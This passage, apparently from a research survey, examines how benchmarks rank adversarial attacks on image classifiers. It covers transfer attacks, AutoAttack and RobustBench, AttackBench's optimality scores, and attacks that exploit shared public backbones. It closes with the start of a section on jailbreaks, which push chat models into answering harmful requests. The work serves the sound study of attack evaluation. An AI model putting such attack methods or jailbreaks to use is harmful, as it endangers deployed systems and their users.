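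Most of these rankings depend on a single source checkpoint. The results on the adversarially trained target, AT, are also hard to interpret because of its clean errors. I-FGSM scored 39.7% on AT and momentum I-FGSM (MI-FGSM) scored 40.6%, a difference of nine of the 1,000 images.

The earlier comparison of attacks on AT suggested that AT would make most of its errors without any attack. ADA had the lowest score of any untargeted attack, 38.4%, so AT's clean error is at most 38.4% unless ADA corrected some of the initial errors.

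If the clean error were exactly 38.4%, it would account for about 97% of I-FGSM's score and 95% of MI-FGSM's (own arithmetic). However, perturbations from a source retrained with DRA succeeded against AT on 70.8% of the images, so they must have made many originally correct predictions wrong.

DRA also had the highest average among the attacks that modify or retrain the source, 86.4% over all 13 models. But the attacks in that group didn't all use the same source checkpoint. Wang and colleagues note that five of them, including DSM, used sources that their designers had trained. DSM, from Yang and colleagues, combines CutMix with another network's predicted labels. It succeeded on 82.5% of images when transferred to the benchmark's ResNet-50. SGM and LinBP reached 100%, but they used that ResNet-50 as their source, so for them this was a white-box test. The averages include the results on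 this model, which puts DSM at a disadvantage, although training its own source probably helped it against the other models.

Small changes to the set of targets would also have changed some rankings. LinBP averaged 46.6% and SGM 46.5%, but without the VGG-16 results, SGM would have led by 1.2 points (own arithmetic).

Wang and colleagues advise researchers to load torchvision's updated ResNet weights with the setting `DEFAULT`. The permanent name, `IMAGENET1K_V2`, would be safer, because the default can change. They also treat a ResNet mainly as a target when giving this advice, but the benchmark's main source model is the ResNet-50, and the newer weights might do worse in that role.

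### Other reasons for a changed ranking

Different model weights are only one possible reason two benchmarks rank attacks differently. Li and colleagues measured several others, and some had larger effects than many published improvements.

NAA's benefit depended on the optimizer. With I-FGSM, NAA lowered the targets' accuracy from 91.58% to 72.65%, averaged over the ten sources. Under the combined optimizer, accuracy was 42.60% with NAA and 42.42% without it, so NAA slightly weakened the attack. Papers that add a new method only to I-FGSM may therefore report a gain that a better optimizer would have produced anyway.

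How well even the best optimizer works depends on the source model. When Li and colleagues added SI, which rescales the image's pixel values, to their combination, the attack from EfficientNetV2-M became stronger, lowering the targets' accuracy from 52.98% to 44.00%. The attack from ResNet-50 became weaker, and the targets' accuracy rose from 35.70% to 42.92%. SI also weakened the attack on all three transformers (ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B), while SE's effect on them was inconsistent.

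An attack can also look better because it uses more gradient calculations. VT, the technique behind VMI-FGSM, computes gradients 20 times per step on noisy copies of the image. Li and colleagues compared VT and two other computationally heavy methods, IR and TAIG, with simple baselines that used the same kinds of random changes and the same number of gradient calculations. The baselines were stronger on average in all three cases. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging gradients over altered images, not from the ideas that distinguish the three methods. Wang and colleagues recommend that papers report how much computation an attack uses.

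FIA and NAA need the attacker to choose a middle layer, and the best choice varies with the source model and optimizer. For FIA on ViT-B, which has 12 blocks, Li and colleagues chose block 2 with I-FGSM and block 12 with the combined optimizer; on DeiT-B, they chose blocks 4 and 12. They made these choices using 500 separate images and the nine main targets. A researcher who reused one checkpoint's layer on another could weaken FIA and mistake the result for an effect of the new weights. But tuning the layer separately for each source may hide how sensitive an attack is to that choice in ordinary use.

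FIA was stronger than NAA on ResNet-50 and VGG-19 at a perturbation budget of 8/255. After Li and colleagues doubled the budget to 16/255, NAA was stronger on all ten source models when added to I-FGSM. With ResNet-50 as the source, the target models' accuracy was 30.41% under NAA and 44.43% under FIA.

**Preprocessing.** A deployed ResNet-50 normally resizes an image to 256 by 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 by 224. This slightly blurs an adversarial perturbation and cuts off its edges. Many earlier transfer studies skipped such steps and fed the perturbed image directly to the target model. When Li and colleagues restored each target's usual preprocessing, average accuracy under I-FGSM rose from 86.16% to 87.79%.

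The 1.6-point change removed about 12% of the attack's successes (own arithmetic), because so few images had fooled the targets. It is also close to the 1.9-point gap between FIA and NAA on ResNet-50, so a difference in preprocessing between two papers could by itself reverse such a close comparison. Within one benchmark, preprocessing changes the order only if it weakens some attacks more than others, and the published averages don't show whether it does. Saving the image can have a similar effect, because it rounds away the smallest changes. Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers save adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them.

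These causes can combine. With TA-Bench's ResNet-50 as the source and a budget of 16/255, NAA beat FIA by 14 points. In Wang and colleagues' tests, with the same source architecture and budget, FIA did better against VGG-16 (71.2% to 61.6%) and NAA did better against ViT (19.5% to 12.6%). TA-Bench used 100 steps of plain I-FGSM, while Wang and colleagues normally used ten steps with momentum for attacks of this type. The targets also differed, and the two ResNet-50s may have had different weights. In the ten-step test, NAA fooled its own source model on only 84.7% of images, so it may have needed more steps.

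## Benchmarks for attacks with full access to the model

Researchers who compare white-box attacks often take their target checkpoints from RobustBench, which began as a ranking of defences. A newer benchmark, AttackBench, ranks attacks.

### How RobustBench scores a model

Designers who want to enter a defence in the ranking need a public paper and must share the checkpoint with the organisers. Croce and colleagues also set three conditions for the classifier: its gradients must generally not be zero, it must always give the same output for the same image, and it must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these conditions often make gradient-based attacks fail without making the model much harder to fool.

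Croce and colleagues then test the model themselves with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

1. APGD is a version of PGD that reduces its step size when progress stalls.
2. APGD-T runs the same search towards particular wrong classes. Its loss compares class scores in a way that does not change if the model multiplies all its scores by a constant.
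3. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.
4. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It uses the model's output scores but no gradients.

RobustBench reports the model's robust accuracy after all four.

Square Attack is also a check on the others. An attack that uses gradients has more information than one that doesn't, so it should normally do better. If Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, AutoAttack issues a warning that its result may be unreliable. This happened with a model by Xiao and colleagues, who had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one reduced it to 7.4%. For such cases, the ranking has a separate column for the lowest robust accuracy that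 any evaluation has found.

The four attacks contribute very unequally. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) ran shortened versions of the sequence on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the success rates at 8/255, without random starting points.

| Attacks run | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | Sparse ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
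| + APGD-T | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.8% | 75.6% |
| + FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 75.6% |
| + Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 86.5% |

On the first three models, the last two attacks broke at most one more image in 1,000. On the WideResNet, they accounted for more than three-quarters of the computation (own arithmetic). On the fourth model, whose defence obscures its gradients, Square Attack added 10.9 points. A test on any of the first three models would have made Square Attack look useless.

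FAB only ran on images that two strong attacks had already failed to break, so its small contribution doesn't mean it is a weak attack. It might have broken most of the other images if it had run first.

Melis and colleagues also found that random starting points made little difference. On the first three models, using random starts changed the full sequence's success rate at 8/255 by at most 0.1 points. The average gap between A³ and ACG on RobustBench models was about four times that.

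### From ranking defences to testing attacks

White-box attacks can fool undefended networks on nearly every image, so those networks are of little use for ranking attacks. Robust models are more useful, and the published AutoAttack result is a strong baseline for each new attack.

However, a model ranks highly in RobustBench only if AutoAttack often fails on it. Some of those failures reflect real robustness, and others occur because AutoAttack missed a perturbation that would have worked. Picking the highest-ranked models selects for both. Suppose two models would each keep 60% accuracy under a perfect attack, but AutoAttack leaves the first with 60.2% and the second with 62%. The second ranks higher, and a new attack has more room to beat AutoAttack on it. The new attack's advantage might disappear on models chosen another way.

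This effect was apparently small at the top of the 2021 ranking. For the three best CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ limit, the lowest known robust accuracy was 0.01 to 0.06 points below AutoAttack's figure. But those lower figures came from AutoAttack combined with one further attack, so a very different method might have found more adversarial examples. On the model by Xiao and colleagues, by contrast, the gap was 11.1 points.

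The admission rules also affect which attacks look strong. They exclude many models on which gradient-based attacks fail, which favours those attacks over methods such as Square Attack. Croce and colleagues note that the best entries are mostly variants of adversarial training with PGD. These models have learned to resist perturbations like PGD's, so an attack that searches differently may do relatively better on them than on other models.

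### Clean accuracy across the collection

The models in RobustBench vary widely in clean accuracy, and most score well below standard models. Bunzel measured the gap for 186 of them in July 2026. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, to three references.

| Ranking | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Best standard model | Median standard model | Same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
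| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −11.4 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −7.1 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −24.3 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −9.5 | −8.5 |

The gap on ImageNet roughly halves or doubles depending on the reference. The best standard model has 91.0% accuracy, but the median is 82.6%, and many robust models use architectures that would not reach 91% even with standard training. The last column comes closest to measuring the accuracy lost to robust training itself, so it is the most useful for a reader who knows only a model's architecture.

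That column has weaknesses too. For 94 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related architecture's instead. On CIFAR-100, restricting the comparison to exact matches reduces the gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points, but it also removes 28 of the 38 models, so the change may partly reflect which models remain. Using torchvision's newer ResNet-50 weights file as the reference, instead of the older one, would widen the gap by 4.7 points for every robust ResNet-50 (own arithmetic).

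For attack comparisons, the spread of clean accuracy within a ranking matters more than the average. In the CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ attacks, clean accuracy ranges from 44.7% to 95.2%. An attack that changed nothing would have a raw success rate of 55.3% on the least accurate model and 4.8% on the most accurate (own arithmetic).

Clean accuracy can even reverse a comparison between whole rankings. AutoAttack reduces average accuracy to 53.4% for the CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ limit and to 46.7% for the ImageNet models. Its raw success rate is therefore higher on ImageNet (53.3% vs. 46.6%), but its conditional rate is higher on CIFAR-10 (38.9% vs. 36.1%, own arithmetic). The two rankings use different perturbation budgets, so neither comparison shows which dataset is harder to defend.

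### The objection to the perturbation budget

RobustBench scores each model at a single perturbation limit. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that its usual limit for CIFAR-10, 8/255, is unrealistically large because a simple detector can recognise the altered images.

Their detector breaks an image down into spatial frequencies and gives the strength of each one to an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest. They attacked an undefended WideResNet-28-10 and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector:

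success under detection = success rate × share of altered images that the detector misses

AutoAttack, DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack all fooled the network on 100% of CIFAR-10 images. When a random forest that used only the input images was added, with the target checkpoint unchanged, success fell to zero for AutoAttack, 53.3% for DeepFool and 42.7% for Carlini and Wagner.

The result reflects the size of the perturbations more than anything specific to AutoAttack. PGD and FGSM also fell to zero with this detector. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack search for the smallest change that fools the model, whereas PGD and FGSM can use the whole budget even when a much smaller change would be enough. Lorenz and colleagues also tried AutoAttack with smaller budgets and concluded that it still changed the images too much.

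The objection is weaker for the robust models that RobustBench ranks. An undefended network is fooled by perturbations far below 8/255, so much of that budget is unnecessary, but robust models often withstand the full amount. Lorenz and colleagues also used standard attacks that were not designed to avoid the detector, whereas an attacker who knew about it could try to avoid it.

Croce and colleagues had already given a different reason for their perturbation budgets. They took the limits from earlier research, which chose them to be small enough that the correct label should stay the same, so any other answer from the model would be wrong even if someone could notice the change. They also acknowledge that resisting small perturbations is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

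### How AttackBench measures an attack

A benchmark can measure an attack at many perturbation sizes instead of choosing one budget. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) does this for 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the attack designers' own code.

**The models.** They used five CIFAR-10 models:

- a standard WideResNet-28-10 with no defence
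- a certified model, trained so that its robustness can be proved for some inputs
- a calibrated model, trained to resist unfamiliar attacks
- an obfuscated model, which obscures its gradients
- an augmented model, trained on adversarial examples and extra generated data

They also used four ImageNet models from RobustBench, an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained models.

The TorchAttacks library's version of APGD was faulty and stopped after one prediction, before computing a gradient, yet it had success rates of 5.2% to 61% on the CIFAR-10 models. Its successes were presumably images that the models already misclassified. If so, clean accuracy was about 95% for the standard model, 39% for the certified model, 90% for the calibrated model, 66% for the obfuscated model and 92% for the augmented model (own arithmetic).

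AttackBench limits each attack to 2,000 passes through the network per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary attack steps. The limit counts both forward passes, which give predictions, and backward passes, which give gradients. After that, AttackBench returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack's code can finish running but can't make progress. AttackBench records the smallest successful perturbation found at any point, because some libraries return the last one even if an earlier one was better.

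Attacks such as APGD search for any error within a given perturbation budget, rather than for the smallest perturbation that causes one. To compare them with attacks that minimise perturbation size, Cinà and colleagues run them ten times per image with different budgets, doubling the budget after a failure and halving it after a success until they can narrow down the smallest one that works. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 100 steps (own arithmetic).

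**The curve and its area.** The result is the smallest perturbation with which the attack fooled the model on each image. From these sizes, Cinà and colleagues plot robust accuracy, ρₐ(ε), against perturbation size, ε. The curve starts at the model's clean accuracy and falls as larger perturbations break more images. The area under it summarises the attack's strength:

A = ∫₀^{ε₀} ρₐ(ε) dε

A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner, so the area under it is smaller. The upper limit, ε₀, is the perturbation size at which a reference combining all the tested attacks succeeds on every image. For each image, the reference takes the smallest successful perturbation that any of the attacks found.

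Areas from different models are not directly comparable, because the curves start at different clean accuracies. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a short follow-up that mainly summarises the AttackBench results, makes the same point. If an attack has an area of 0.72 on a model with 90% clean accuracy and breaks correct predictions at the same rate on a model with 60% clean accuracy, its area on the second model is only 0.48. The attack looks stronger there only because the second model had fewer correct predictions to lose.

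### Local and global optimality

Cinà and colleagues correct for this with a score called local optimality. If ρ is the model's clean accuracy, A the attack's area and A* the area of the combined reference, then

local optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

The accompanying text shows that ρ is clean accuracy, although the printed formula has ρ(ε₀), which would normally mean accuracy at the largest perturbation. The product ρ · ε₀ is the area for an attack that never changes a correct prediction. The score therefore runs from 0 for such an attack to 1 for one that matches the reference.

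For example, if clean accuracy is 0.90, the largest perturbation is 2, the reference's area is 0.60 and the attack's area is 0.72, the score is

(1.80 − 0.72) / (1.80 − 0.60) = 0.90

On the model with 60% clean accuracy, both areas shrink by a third, and the score is (1.20 − 0.48) / (1.20 − 0.40), which is also 0.90. Clean accuracy always cancels out because it is a factor of every term. Local optimality is therefore the attack's conditional success rate, averaged over all perturbation sizes up to ε₀, divided by the same average for the reference. In the example, the two averages are 60% and 66.7% (own arithmetic).

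Global optimality is the average of an attack's local scores over M models:

global optimality = (1/M) · (LO₁ + LO₂ + … + LO_M)

It gives every model equal weight, regardless of clean accuracy.

The scores depend on which attacks form the reference. If a new attack reduced the reference's area in the example from 0.60 to 0.50, the old attack's score would fall from 0.90 to 0.83, although its own results had not changed. On a single model, the new attack lowers all existing scores by the same proportion and keeps their order. It can still change the order of scores averaged across models, because it may improve the reference much more on some models than on others.

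The hardest image to break also affects the scores, because it sets ε₀. If one image raised ε₀ from 2 to 4 without noticeably increasing either area, the score in the example would rise from 0.90 to 0.96 (own arithmetic). A gap of a few points can therefore mean different things on different models.

### Which attacks lead on which models

Cinà and colleagues found that the attack with the highest global optimality differed by perturbation norm. APGD-T led under the ℓ∞ norm, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. DDN, which adjusts the direction and size of a perturbation separately, led on both datasets under the ℓ2 norm. σ-zero led on both under the ℓ0 norm, which counts the changed values. Under the ℓ1 norm, which sums the sizes of the changes, PDPGD led on CIFAR-10 and APGD led on ImageNet.

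Some scores change a lot between models, which the averages don't show. The table shows the local optimality (%) of six ℓ∞ attacks on the CIFAR-10 models, with averages calculated from the rounded scores. BIM is another name for I-FGSM, CW is the Carlini and Wagner attack, and FMN is another attack that searches for small perturbations.

| Attack | Standard | Certified | Calibrated | Obfuscated | Augmented | Average |
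|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-T | 99.5 | 97.6 | 96.2 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 97.6 |
| APGD | 99.0 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 93.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| BIM | 98.4 | 95.1 | 98.3 | 83.5 | 98.0 | 94.7 |
| FMN | 97.0 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 81.1 | 98.7 | 90.4 |
| FAB | 97.7 | 96.6 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 98.4 | 78.3 |
| CW | 61.0 | 77.0 | 0.6 | 81.4 | 94.9 | 63.0 |

FAB was within three points of APGD on four models but almost ineffective on the obfuscated one. It fooled that model on 99.9% of images, but only with very large perturbations. Without the obfuscated model, FAB would have the third-highest average of all the ℓ∞ attacks, and APGD would replace APGD-T in first place (own arithmetic).

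One likely reason FAB failed is that it uses the size of the gradient as well as its direction to estimate the distance to the boundary between two classes, so a defence that distorts the size makes the estimate wrong. DeepFool makes a similar estimate and scored only 0.9% on the same model. By contrast, APGD uses only the sign of each gradient value under the ℓ∞ norm. Cinà and colleagues note that nearly all the leading attacks discard the gradient's original size.

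The ℓ2 results include another reversal. ALMA tied for first on the standard model and came first on the augmented one, with scores of 98.9% and 98.4%. It would have ranked first in an evaluation of only those two models. But it scored 62.5% on the calibrated model and 37.6% on the obfuscated one, and DDN's average over all five models was 17 points higher than ALMA's (own arithmetic).

By contrast, σ-zero came first on all five CIFAR-10 models, by 3.9 to 21.4 points, even though some of the models were very different.

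The reversals show that a single unusual model can determine an average. But the models differ in architecture, defence and training data, so the reversals don't show that the attacks would rank differently on two ordinary checkpoints of one architecture.

In the published tables, scores for implementations with low success rates are unreliable, because the calculation behind them seems to treat failed attacks differently from the printed formula. Under that formula, an attack that changes nothing should score zero, yet the faulty version of APGD that stopped after one prediction has ℓ∞ scores of 56% to 66%. This problem should have little effect on the six attacks in the table above, which all succeeded on at least 95% of images when perturbation size was unlimited.

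### Model or implementation

The same attack on the same checkpoint can give very different results when run with different code. Cinà and colleagues found this with APGD when it minimised the sum of the changes to an image. On CIFAR-10, the designers' code had a global optimality of 90.9%, while the version in ART, a widely available library, had about 26%. The 2025 follow-up attributes the higher figure to another library, AdvLib, but the results for individual models show that it belongs to the designers' code.

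| APGD implementation | Standard | Certified | Calibrated | Obfuscated | Augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 96 | 83 | 89 | 91 | 97 |
| ART | 12 | 33 | 42 | 37 | 3 |

Changing the model altered the original code's score by at most 14 points, while changing the library altered the score by 47 to 94 points. Cinà and colleagues trace the difference between libraries to one default setting. ART starts the attack from five random points and the original code starts from one, so ART's version runs out of passes before it can try smaller perturbations. Without a computing limit, the extra starts would make the test take longer but shouldn't make the attack weaker.

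For FAB under the ℓ∞ norm, the choice of model affected the score far more than the choice of implementation. Three implementations all scored below 5% on the obfuscated model, and their scores were within two points of one another on each of the other four models.

The effect of an implementation can also depend on the model. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the original APGD code scored slightly higher than AdvLib's version on CIFAR-10, by 97.5% to 96.2% (own arithmetic), but on ImageNet it scored 39.1% and AdvLib's scored 97.0%. Cinà and colleagues note that the two versions use different loss functions by default, though they did not test whether this explains the whole gap. On the obfuscated CIFAR-10 model, the choice of code determined which attack ranked first. APGD-T beat APGD by 94.7% to 93.2% with the original code, but lost by 95.8% to 92.7% with AdvLib's.

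A weak implementation of an older attack can make a new one look better than it is. Under the ℓ∞ norm, PDPGD appears 31.4 points stronger than ART's version of APGD on the augmented model and 4.8 points weaker on the calibrated model. The original implementation of APGD is stronger than PDPGD on all five models.

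## Targets built from public checkpoints

Researchers use transfer attacks to estimate what attackers could do to a system they cannot inspect. But if the source and target models both come from public collections, they may have more in common than a real attacker could count on. They may share training data, as most ImageNet classifiers do, or much of a training recipe.

They may even share weights, because developers often fine-tune a public model: they take its trained weights, called the backbone, and continue training on a new task. If a developer keeps the backbone B fixed and trains only some new final layers, h, the finished model is

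f(x) = h(B(x))

An attacker who downloads the public checkpoint B can compute exactly how a perturbation changes B(x), and only h is unknown. If the developer retrains all the weights, the attacker's copy of B only approximates the target's version.

### Models inside Android apps

Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, looked for reused weights in 62,822 Android apps. They extracted 267 models in TensorFlow Lite, a format for running networks on phones. Of these, 182 were identical copies from one Google framework. They compared the other 85 with the 91 models on TensorFlow Hub, Google's collection of pretrained models.

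To compare two networks, they listed the layers of each and found the longest sequence of layers that appears in both, in the same order:

structural similarity = 2 × matching layers / total layers in both networks

For networks with similar structures, they also measured the longest run of consecutive layers with identical weights, as a share of all layers compared.

The paper reports that 43 of the 85 models (51%) were more than 80% similar in structure to a public model. Its introduction gives 61%, which seems to be the share that resembled models in other apps. Thirty of the 43 matched a version of MobileNet, and six shared more than 95% of their parameters with the public model.

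Huang and colleagues then attacked ten models fine-tuned from MobileNet, including a plant identifier and a skin cancer classifier. They ran 11 attacks on ten images per model, first using the matching public checkpoint as the source and then a randomly chosen one. The average success rate was 23% with the matching checkpoint and 7% with the random one. With the matching checkpoint, attacks succeeded more often on targets that were more similar to it (correlation 0.93).

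The threefold difference may understate how much the right checkpoint helps, because some successes were probably on images the models misclassified even without an attack. The paper doesn't report clean accuracy for the ten models, but on a Pokémon classifier, each of the 11 attacks from a random checkpoint succeeded on exactly two of the ten images. On the skin cancer classifier, ten attacks succeeded on three images and one on four. Every attack from either source succeeded on at least two images on the Pokémon classifier, three on the skin cancer classifier, and one on the plant identifier.

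The simplest explanation is that the models misclassified those six images before any attack. If so, the success rates on the remaining images are 17.6% with the matching checkpoint and 0.8% with a random one, a ratio of about 23 (own arithmetic). But the random checkpoints may also have had different architectures, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights.

Another survey of mobile apps, *Smart at what cost?* (2021), found that 4.2% of models differed in at most three layers, which suggests that developers had fine-tuned only a small part of an existing network. This method misses models whose developers retrained every layer, so the low figure doesn't contradict the Android study. *A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) found that computer vision was still the main use of deep learning in the apps it examined. These surveys cover models stored on phones,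 where researchers can extract the weights. They don't show how often companies use public weights on their own servers. Both counts of reuse are also now five years old.

### What an attacker gains from knowing the backbone

Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, tested which facts about a fine-tuned target help an attacker most. They trained 352 models from 21 public backbones and made about 20,000 comparisons between sources and targets. Each source shared the target's backbone but could differ from it in three ways:

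- the dataset used for fine-tuning
- the tuning mode, meaning whether fine-tuning changed all the weights or only the new final layers
- the depth, meaning whether there were one or three new layers

For each combination, the paper measures how far transfer success fell below white-box success on the same target. Not knowing the tuning mode reduced transfer success the most, followed by not knowing the dataset and then the depth. The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in charts.

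Tuning mode may have mattered partly because of how vulnerable the targets were, rather than because of what the attacker knew. Attacks transferred easily to targets in which only the final layers were new, sometimes succeeding almost as often as white-box attacks. When fine-tuning had changed all the weights, attacks transferred much less well, and knowing more about the target hardly helped.

Arakelyan and colleagues also tested a "backbone attack", which needs only the public weights. It uses PGD to maximise

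1 − cos(B(x), B(x′))

so that the backbone represents the altered image as differently as possible from the original. This attack transferred better than almost all of those from fine-tuned sources. It also beat Square Attack, but that attack had only ten queries per image. The paper itself notes that query-based attacks typically need between 1,000 and 100,000, so this was a weak baseline.

Another test compared the backbone attack with attacks from source models that shared the target's dataset, tuning mode and depth but had different final weights. The backbone attack did at least as well on average, and the paper concludes that knowing the backbone is as useful as knowing everything else about the training. However, those source models started from the same public backbone as the targets, so the attacker had the backbone's weights in both cases.

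The study has no source models with unrelated backbones, so it can't show how much of the transfer came from shared ancestry. Its success rates also aren't adjusted for clean accuracy, and some targets may have been inaccurate before the attack. For backbones pre-trained to colour black-and-white images, average transfer success was 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100, close to the 90% and 99% error rates expected from random guessing. Three of these backbones also had the same rate on a flower dataset, 24.91%, despite differences in architecture or pre-training data. That could happen if the fine-tuned models had all collapsed to the same few predictions, but the paper doesn't report their clean accuracy.

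### Three public backbones with one architecture

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024; a different group from the one behind BlackboxBench) gives a clearer example of a checkpoint changing which attack looks stronger. The researchers fine-tuned each of three public checkpoints of ViT-Base, a vision transformer, on ten datasets. The AugReg checkpoint was trained with ordinary supervision, while DINO and MAE were trained without labels, MAE by reconstructing hidden parts of images.

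They attacked each fine-tuned model using the public checkpoint it was built from, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. NRDM distorts the network's features at one layer, here the eighth. PAP uses a single perturbation for every image and targets the early layers. DTA, the paper's new attack, searches for the most vulnerable layers of each checkpoint. The table gives average success rates for models in which fine-tuning changed all the weights.

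| Public checkpoint | NRDM | PAP | DTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugReg | 93.60% | 34.39% | 96.44% |
| DINO | 82.47% | 23.02% | 88.13% |
| MAE | 71.41% | 94.74% | 94.77% |

NRDM beat PAP by 59 points on both AugReg and DINO but lost by 23 points on MAE. For each checkpoint, the same attack won on all ten datasets.

The clean errors were the same for both attacks, so the choice of layer probably explains the difference in their results. Zheng and colleagues found that MAE was most vulnerable in its first three layers, DINO in the middle and AugReg in the last two. They suggest that MAE depends more on its early layers because it has to rebuild images from them. One of the paper's later tables repeats four of PAP's DINO results under AugReg, so at least one set seems to be mislabelled, but PAP is far behind NRDM in both.

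### When shared ancestry is a fair assumption

Some experiments give the attacker the same pretrained weights that the target was built from. This is reasonable if the target represents an app whose developer fine-tuned MobileNet, but it may greatly overstate the attacker's chances if the target represents an unknown commercial system.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) classifies 164 attacks by what attackers can learn from the target and what data they have. It treats a pretrained model as an indirect source of data, because an attacker who downloads one benefits from its training images even without seeing them. It therefore classifies an attack that uses such a model by how much those images overlap with the target's training data.

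The most common assumption for transfer attacks was complete overlap between the attacker's data and the target's training data. Suya and colleagues consider the no-overlap setting closest to real commercial services, whose training data is often secret. They think attackers in practice will often have plenty of similar data from a different source, but they found no transfer attack designed for that case.

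*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) makes a similar distinction for fine-tuned models. It considers attackers with full, partial or no direct knowledge of the backbone. None of these attackers know what task the developer fine-tuned it for.

Overlap in training data often affects how well attacks transfer between models, but not always in the expected direction. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of ResNets that shared between none and all of their training images. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, attacks tended to transfer better when the models shared more images (correlations of about 0.8), but on CIFAR-10 they tended to transfer worse (−0.43). The researchers could not explain the difference.

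Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) collected separate image sets for the same tasks from Google and Bing for *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, so that source and target models could learn the same classes from different images. They report that, across 13,000 tests, attacks were weaker when the models differed in data source, architecture or class balance. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same framework to systems that detect faked images, on the grounds that attackers rarely share the defender's data.

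Attacks can still transfer to commercial systems whose training is unknown. In *S4ST* (2024), a targeted attack computed on one ResNet-50 succeeded in 69.6% of attempts on average against image-labelling services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu. Only the Baidu test included unmodified images as a control, and they never produced the target label, so the service's ordinary mistakes can't explain that result. But the companies may have used public data or weights themselves, so these tests don't rule out that their models share training data or weights with the ResNet-50.

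### Order or level

To test whether shared ancestry changes the ranking of attacks or only their success rates, researchers could attack one fine-tuned target from both its own backbone and an unrelated network with the same architecture and similar accuracy. None of the studies in this section made that comparison for a range of attacks.

The Android study comes closest. The table gives each attack's successes out of 100 images, ten from each app model. BIM is another name for the iterated attack I-FGSM.

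| Attack | Matching checkpoint | Random checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | 40 | 7 |
| BIM, ℓ∞ | 39 | 7 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 29 | 7 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 28 | 8 |
| FGSM | 27 | 7 |
| NewtonFool | 21 | 6 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 21 | 6 |
| BIM, ℓ2 | 17 | 8 |
| DDN | 9 | 6 |
| DeepFool | 9 | 6 |
| Boundary | 8 | 6 |

The ℓ2 version of BIM ranks eighth with the matching checkpoint and ties for first with a random one, but the results from random checkpoints are all within two images of each other. If six images were clean errors, five of the attacks succeeded on no images with a random checkpoint, and the rest succeeded on one or two. These differences are too small to establish the true order of the attacks.

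Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned some targets by updating all the weights and others with LoRA and AdaptFormer, which leave the original weights fixed and train small additions. Average success rose for all three attacks when the backbone stayed fixed. For PAP, it was 50.7% with full fine-tuning and 66.5% with AdaptFormer. The order of the attacks on each checkpoint stayed the same, except that PAP overtook DTA by 0.1 points on MAE with AdaptFormer. In this experiment, keeping the backbone fixed mainly changed the success rates rather than the ranking, but every target was still built from the attacker's checkpoint.

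Some rankings also hold on commercial systems. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google, using source models based on torchvision's networks. Single-step attacks transferred better than iterated ones, as in earlier laboratory studies. But although VGG networks had been the best source models in the laboratory, no architecture was consistently best against the commercial services.

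There is still reason to expect shared ancestry to favour some attacks over others. The backbone attack and NRDM disrupt a network's internal features, so they should benefit most when the target has kept the layers that produce those features. Many other transfer attacks vary the image or smooth the gradient to avoid depending on one network's details, and this should help more when the target is unrelated.

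Access to a pretrained model can also change a ranking if only one of the attacks has it. Suya and colleagues tested one paper's claim that its attack beat an older one that queries the target. The claim no longer held when they gave the older attack a source model as well.

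## Comparisons of attacks on language models

Attacks on a language model alter the text it receives. If the model is a classifier, such as a spam filter, clean error is still the share of unmodified inputs it gets wrong. But many attacks are jailbreaks, which are meant to make a chat model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. For jailbreaks, the counterpart of clean error is baseline compliance, the share of the same requests that the model answers without an attack.

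### Compliance without an attack

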